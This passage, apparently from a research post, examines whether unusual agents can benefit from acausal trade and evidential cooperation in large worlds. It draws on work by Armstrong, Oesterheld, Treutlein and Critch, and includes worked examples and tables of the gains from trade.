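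A commenter on Davidson's post replied that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Distant agents could only simulate a sample and base their trading decisions on its statistical properties, so each civilisation would have an incentive to take the benefits without helping others. This is close to Armstrong's reasoning. Davidson answered that if every civilisation simulated a million others, each would on average have a million simulators. Those simulators could then choose to help only the civilisations they had seen helping others. He left open whether civilisations could reach that arrangement.

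Another commenter pointed out that people who run simulations for entertainment might repeat an event ten times and keep the most entertaining result. Unusual dictators would then appear more often in simulations than in reality, but traders would offer less in exchange for the information, which gives Armstrong's remark some support.

The disagreement depends on how the simulators use what they see. If they use it to estimate how civilisations like ours behave, one defecting dictator among 1,000 lowers their gifts by only 0.001. Under Davidson's arrangement, the simulators would respond to the particular civilisation they had watched, and the dictator could lose everything they would have given. But their simulation would have to match the real civilisation closely enough to include the coincidence that put this dictator in charge.

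## Whether rarity ends trade

At the end of *Acausal trade: being unusual*, Armstrong suggests that if every agent is unusual enough, and their utilities differ enough, there may be no acausal trade at all. Nobody could work out which other agents exist, so nobody would know whom to help. At the end of the series, he adds other reasons why trade networks might be small, such as incompatible values, different ideas of fairness, and agents whose makers designed them not to trade.

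He also gives a reason to think that a lot of trade happens anyway. The number of possible agents may be absurdly high, so even if each one is improbable, the small gains could add up. In the mirror-image trade, a partner that exists with probability q is worth q²/2, so it takes 1/q² such partners to match one that certainly exists. If q is one in a thousand, that means a million possible partners, about a thousand of which would exist. Armstrong thinks such large numbers are probably necessary, because an agent has to guess so much about partners it can only imagine.

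He puts no figures on either claim. Work on ECL, which began a few months after his series, makes it possible to compare them.

### Help from agents one cannot help

Oesterheld proposed the idea now called ECL in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He starts with a game, adapted from Hofstadter, that extends the twin prisoner's dilemma to twenty people who think alike. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives the defector $5, so each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Oesterheld argues that agents in a large universe are in the same position when they can help each other's values while giving up little themselves.

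Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) differs from acausal trade as people usually describe it, in which each agent has a model of the other, perhaps from its source code, and cooperates only if the other would. Such agents can get stuck in an endless loop, each trying to predict the other's prediction of itself. They can sometimes escape the loop, but ECL avoids it because the agents' similarity already links their decisions. Treutlein doubts that this difference is fundamental, because an agent in ECL still has to judge what a similar but not identical mind would do in a similar but not identical situation, while that mind makes the same judgement about the agent.

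In ECL, unlike in two-way trade, an unusual agent can receive help from agents other than the ones it helps. Oesterheld describes six players in a circle, each of whom can give the next player $5 or keep $2. No two players can help each other, but if they reason alike they should all cooperate, since each then receives $5 instead of $2. Similarly, an agent with rare values could help a common type of agent that has never thought of it, and receive help from a third type that has.

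In an example from Oesterheld, the inhabitants of simple universes see no reason to believe in other universes, so they help only one another and don't repay help from more complex universes. He argues that the inhabitants of more complex universes should help them anyway, because doing so makes it more likely that the helpers will themselves receive help from agents they cannot help. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, he adds that recipients don't need to be able to check whether anyone helped them.

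None of this is much use to an agent that nobody can help. In another of Oesterheld's games, the players stand in a long line and each can help only the next. If they don't know their positions, they should all cooperate, since almost everyone has a player in front who could help them. If they do know, the first player has nothing to gain by cooperating and defects. The second can foresee this and defects too, and so on down the line. Updateless players would still cooperate, since they would have agreed to do so before learning their positions. An agent that knows its values are too strange for anyone to guess has no more reason to cooperate than the first player does, and Oesterheld includes knowable values among the conditions for taking part. Its defection would do less damage than the first player's, because agents with ordinary values have many possible helpers and lose little if one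 drops out.

Armstrong also warns against excluding agents, except those that don't cooperate acausally at all. Excluding those is safe because every cooperator knows that the rule won't affect it. But an agent that looks for narrower rules to exclude others should expect others to look for rules that exclude it. Ignoring all rare values is therefore risky for any agent whose own values might seem rare to others.

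An unusual way of making decisions is a more direct problem, because ECL depends on agents reasoning similarly. In a two-player game, suppose that cooperating raises the chance that the other player cooperates from 20% to 80%. By Oesterheld's formula, the help each player receives must be worth at least 1.67 times what each gives up. If the chance rises only from 45% to 55%, the help must be worth at least ten times what each gives up.

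### A small share of a large world

Treutlein turns ECL into a bargaining model with n agents, each in its own universe. Writing p(t′ | t) for the belief of an agent of type t that another agent is of type t′, he gives its expected utility as:

what it does for itself + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × (what an agent of type t′ does for it)

The sum runs over all types, including the agent's own. If n is large, the second part is so much bigger that the agent can ignore the first. The main drawback of cooperating is then that other agents of its own type also cooperate, and so do less for the values they share with it.

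*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, gives a numerical example in which 10,000 of a million agents share your values. You can take $1 for your own values or spread $3 evenly over everyone's. Either choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.002 more likely to do the same, and each agent with other values 0.001 more likely. In total, taking the dollar is worth about $21 to your values, and spreading the money about $30.

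If only 100 agents share your values, the same calculation gives $1.20 for taking the dollar and $0.30 for spreading the money. You gain from cooperating only if your type has more than about 1,000 members. In a population of a billion, a type with the same share as before, one in 10,000, has 100,000 members. Spreading the money is then worth about $300, compared with $201 for taking the dollar. This supports Armstrong's point about large numbers, since a type can be a tiny fraction of the population and still gain from cooperating if it has enough members.

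Large numbers also make up for weak links between agents' decisions. If every link were half as strong, both totals would fall by about half and the choice would stay the same. The choice depends on how strongly an agent's decisions are linked to those of agents with other values, compared with those of agents that share its values. In the original example, cooperation stops being worthwhile when links to agents with other values are less than about a third as strong as links to agents with the same values. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes the real ratio as highly contested. An agent is likely to fall below the threshold if its unusual way of deciding is common among those who share its values and rare among everyone else.

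### When everyone agrees on who is rare

Treutlein's first example has two types of agent, with prior probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Agents' types are independent, so an agent that learns its own type learns nothing about the others, and everyone holds the same beliefs. Utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. Without a deal, each agent serves only its own values, so the common type gets 0.75 and the rare type gets 0.25.

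Treutlein uses the Nash bargaining solution to choose the compromise, weighting each type by its prior probability. The common type's utility rises to about 0.92 and the rare type's to about 0.39. The common type gains slightly more in absolute terms (0.17 against 0.14), but the rare type gains far more relative to its starting utility (about 55% against 23%).

Under this deal, every agent spends about 85% of its resources on the common type's values and 15% on the rare type's. The rare type's values therefore receive a smaller share of all resources than the quarter its members control. These values still do better than they would without the deal, because the first resources spent on a value achieve the most, and the rare type's values now get some resources in every universe.

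The same method gives a gain of about 62% for a much rarer type, one with a prior probability of 1%, and the gain stays close to 62% however rare the type becomes. But the common type gains only about 1%, and when it trades with a type that makes up a millionth of the population, it gains about a millionth. If working out what the rare type wants uses up more than it would gain, the common type has no reason to trade, even though the rare type may have a lot to gain.

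### When each type thinks its own kind is common

In the second example, the two types start out equally probable, but each agent takes its own type as evidence about the others. It believes that any other agent shares its type with probability p. An agent that learns from its own existence can end up with beliefs like these.

With square-root returns, each type's gain is √(1 − 2p(1 − p))/p − 1, as a fraction of what it would get without a deal. Treutlein then uses logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same utility. The table applies his formulas to three values of p.

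| Belief that another agent is of one's own type | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Gain, logarithmic returns, 10⁹ units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

In the square-root column, the gain falls roughly as the square of the probability each agent assigns to the other type, which is Armstrong's double decrease. At p = 0.9, each agent devotes only about 1.2% of its resources to the other type.

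With logarithmic returns, each agent spends 10% of its resources on the other type at p = 0.9. If it has 10⁹ units, that tenth gives the other type 89% of the utility that the whole amount would. Agents can therefore do a lot for others who probably don't exist while giving up little, and the gain from trade falls roughly in proportion to the belief that the others exist. The double decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish, so an unusual agent would lose less in a world where everyone has vast resources and soon runs out of good uses for them.

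The two square-root examples show that disagreement about which type is rare can sharply reduce the gains from trade. In the first, the common type thinks there is a 1/4 chance that another agent is of the other type, and it gains 23%. In the second, at p = 0.75, each type also gives the other a 1/4 chance but gains only 5.4%. The rare type in the first example agrees that it is rare, so it values the common type's help highly and accepts terms that favour the common type. In the second, each type thinks the other is rare, so each expects little from the other.

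Armstrong's unusual agent can disagree with distant agents in this way. Treutlein derives all beliefs from one prior that everyone knows, and warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely. He leaves this for future work, but ECL is not currently a research priority for the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to its *Overview* of the field.

Doubts about how other agents make decisions can have a similar effect. Treutlein treats these doubts as a lower weight on the other agents' type. In a large world, equal doubt about every type changes nothing, because only the relative weights matter. But suppose an agent thinks the two types are equally common, and that 90% of its own type but only 30% of the other reason as it does. It then gives its own type three times the weight of the other. If the other type has the same doubts in reverse, this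 is the p = 0.75 case again, and with square-root returns the gain falls from 41% to 5.4% of what the cooperating agents would have achieved without a deal.

### As many types as agents

Treutlein says it is unclear what happens when there are as many types as agents. Each type might then have only one member, so an agent could no longer ignore what it does for itself. If all the types had different values, he thinks the situation might be more like a world with only a few agents. This is close to Armstrong's extreme case, in which every agent is unusual.

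Suppose n agents exist, and each has values picked at random from M equally likely possibilities, where M is so large that hardly any two agents want the same thing. Returns grow with the square root of the resources spent, and every agent divides its resources between its own values and all the others in the proportion that is best for everyone on average. Each agent's expected utility is then √(1 + n²/M) times what it could achieve alone. This rough calculation suggests that the gains from trade depend on how large n² is relative to M. With a billion agents, the results are as follows.

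| Possible value systems | Expected utility compared with acting alone |
|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 41% more |
| 10²⁰ | 0.5% more |

Trade can thus flourish even if no two agents share the same values. It declines once the number of possible value systems exceeds the square of the number of agents. Ten times as many agents can support trade across a hundred times as many possible value systems, so Armstrong's large numbers help if they are numbers of existing agents. If only the number of possible kinds of agent grows, the gains from trade shrink.

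In practice, trade would end sooner than the table suggests. With 10¹⁸ possible value systems, each agent would have to divide half its resources among all of them, even though almost none are held by any agent. If identifying and serving each one took even a tiny fixed amount of resources, that would use up the gains from trade. Armstrong's pessimistic conclusion is therefore plausible if values vary that much and agents have to serve them one at a time.

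Agents may also leave out a partner they know about, if it can do little for them. Treutlein describes three agents that would get 3 each without a deal. Two of them can get 5 each by cooperating. They can also help the third, which can offer little in return. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, so the first two would do better without the third. Treutlein suggests changing the disagreement point, the outcome that counts as having no deal, so that no group can gain by splitting off. An agent with little to offer would then have to accept less.

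### Norms instead of partners

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that one-to-one deals are inefficient. An agent should work out what distant civilisations value as a whole and produce that, because many of them will then reward it at once. Critch also thinks that agreement about norms matters more than trade. Agents can find these norms without simulating anyone, by reasoning as moral philosophers do about what others who reflect on the same question would accept.

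His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a yard or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. On a cosmic scale, this means a civilisation should somehow get another's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of itself, even if the two can never interact.

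In Armstrong's cost model, serving many agents at once is attractive because only the expected number of partners matters when a single act helps them all. A hundred possible partners, each with a 0.1 chance of existing, are then worth as much as ten certain ones, instead of a tenth as much. Widely shared norms could therefore still work with a degree of variety among agents that would make separate deals worthless.

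An agent with strange values could benefit from a norm of respecting boundaries even if no one else knows the agent exists. This avoids Armstrong's initial difficulty, that distant agents cannot serve an agent they don't expect. But leaving an agent alone is much less than helping it. If the agent cares mostly about having more of some odd thing in distant places, the norm does little for it, because nobody has a reason to make that thing.

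A rare type of civilisation would also have little say over the norms. Critch compares the process to one in which each civilisation has some kind of vote, and a rare type has few votes. The norms might even forbid what it values most. One reader objected that human moral philosophy probably reflects peculiarities of life on Earth, and that most civilisations might share some norm that has never occurred to us. In that case humans would be among the unusual agents, and might break the norm without knowing it.

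Another reader, comparing the proposal with ECL, suggested that the cooperators are those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them, and that anyone who tries to exploit them is automatically excluded. That works if distant agents can predict who will cheat. An agent whose decision process is unrelated to anyone else's could break a norm without changing what others do, and still benefit when they follow it, just as the exceptional dictator keeps the help meant for humanity.
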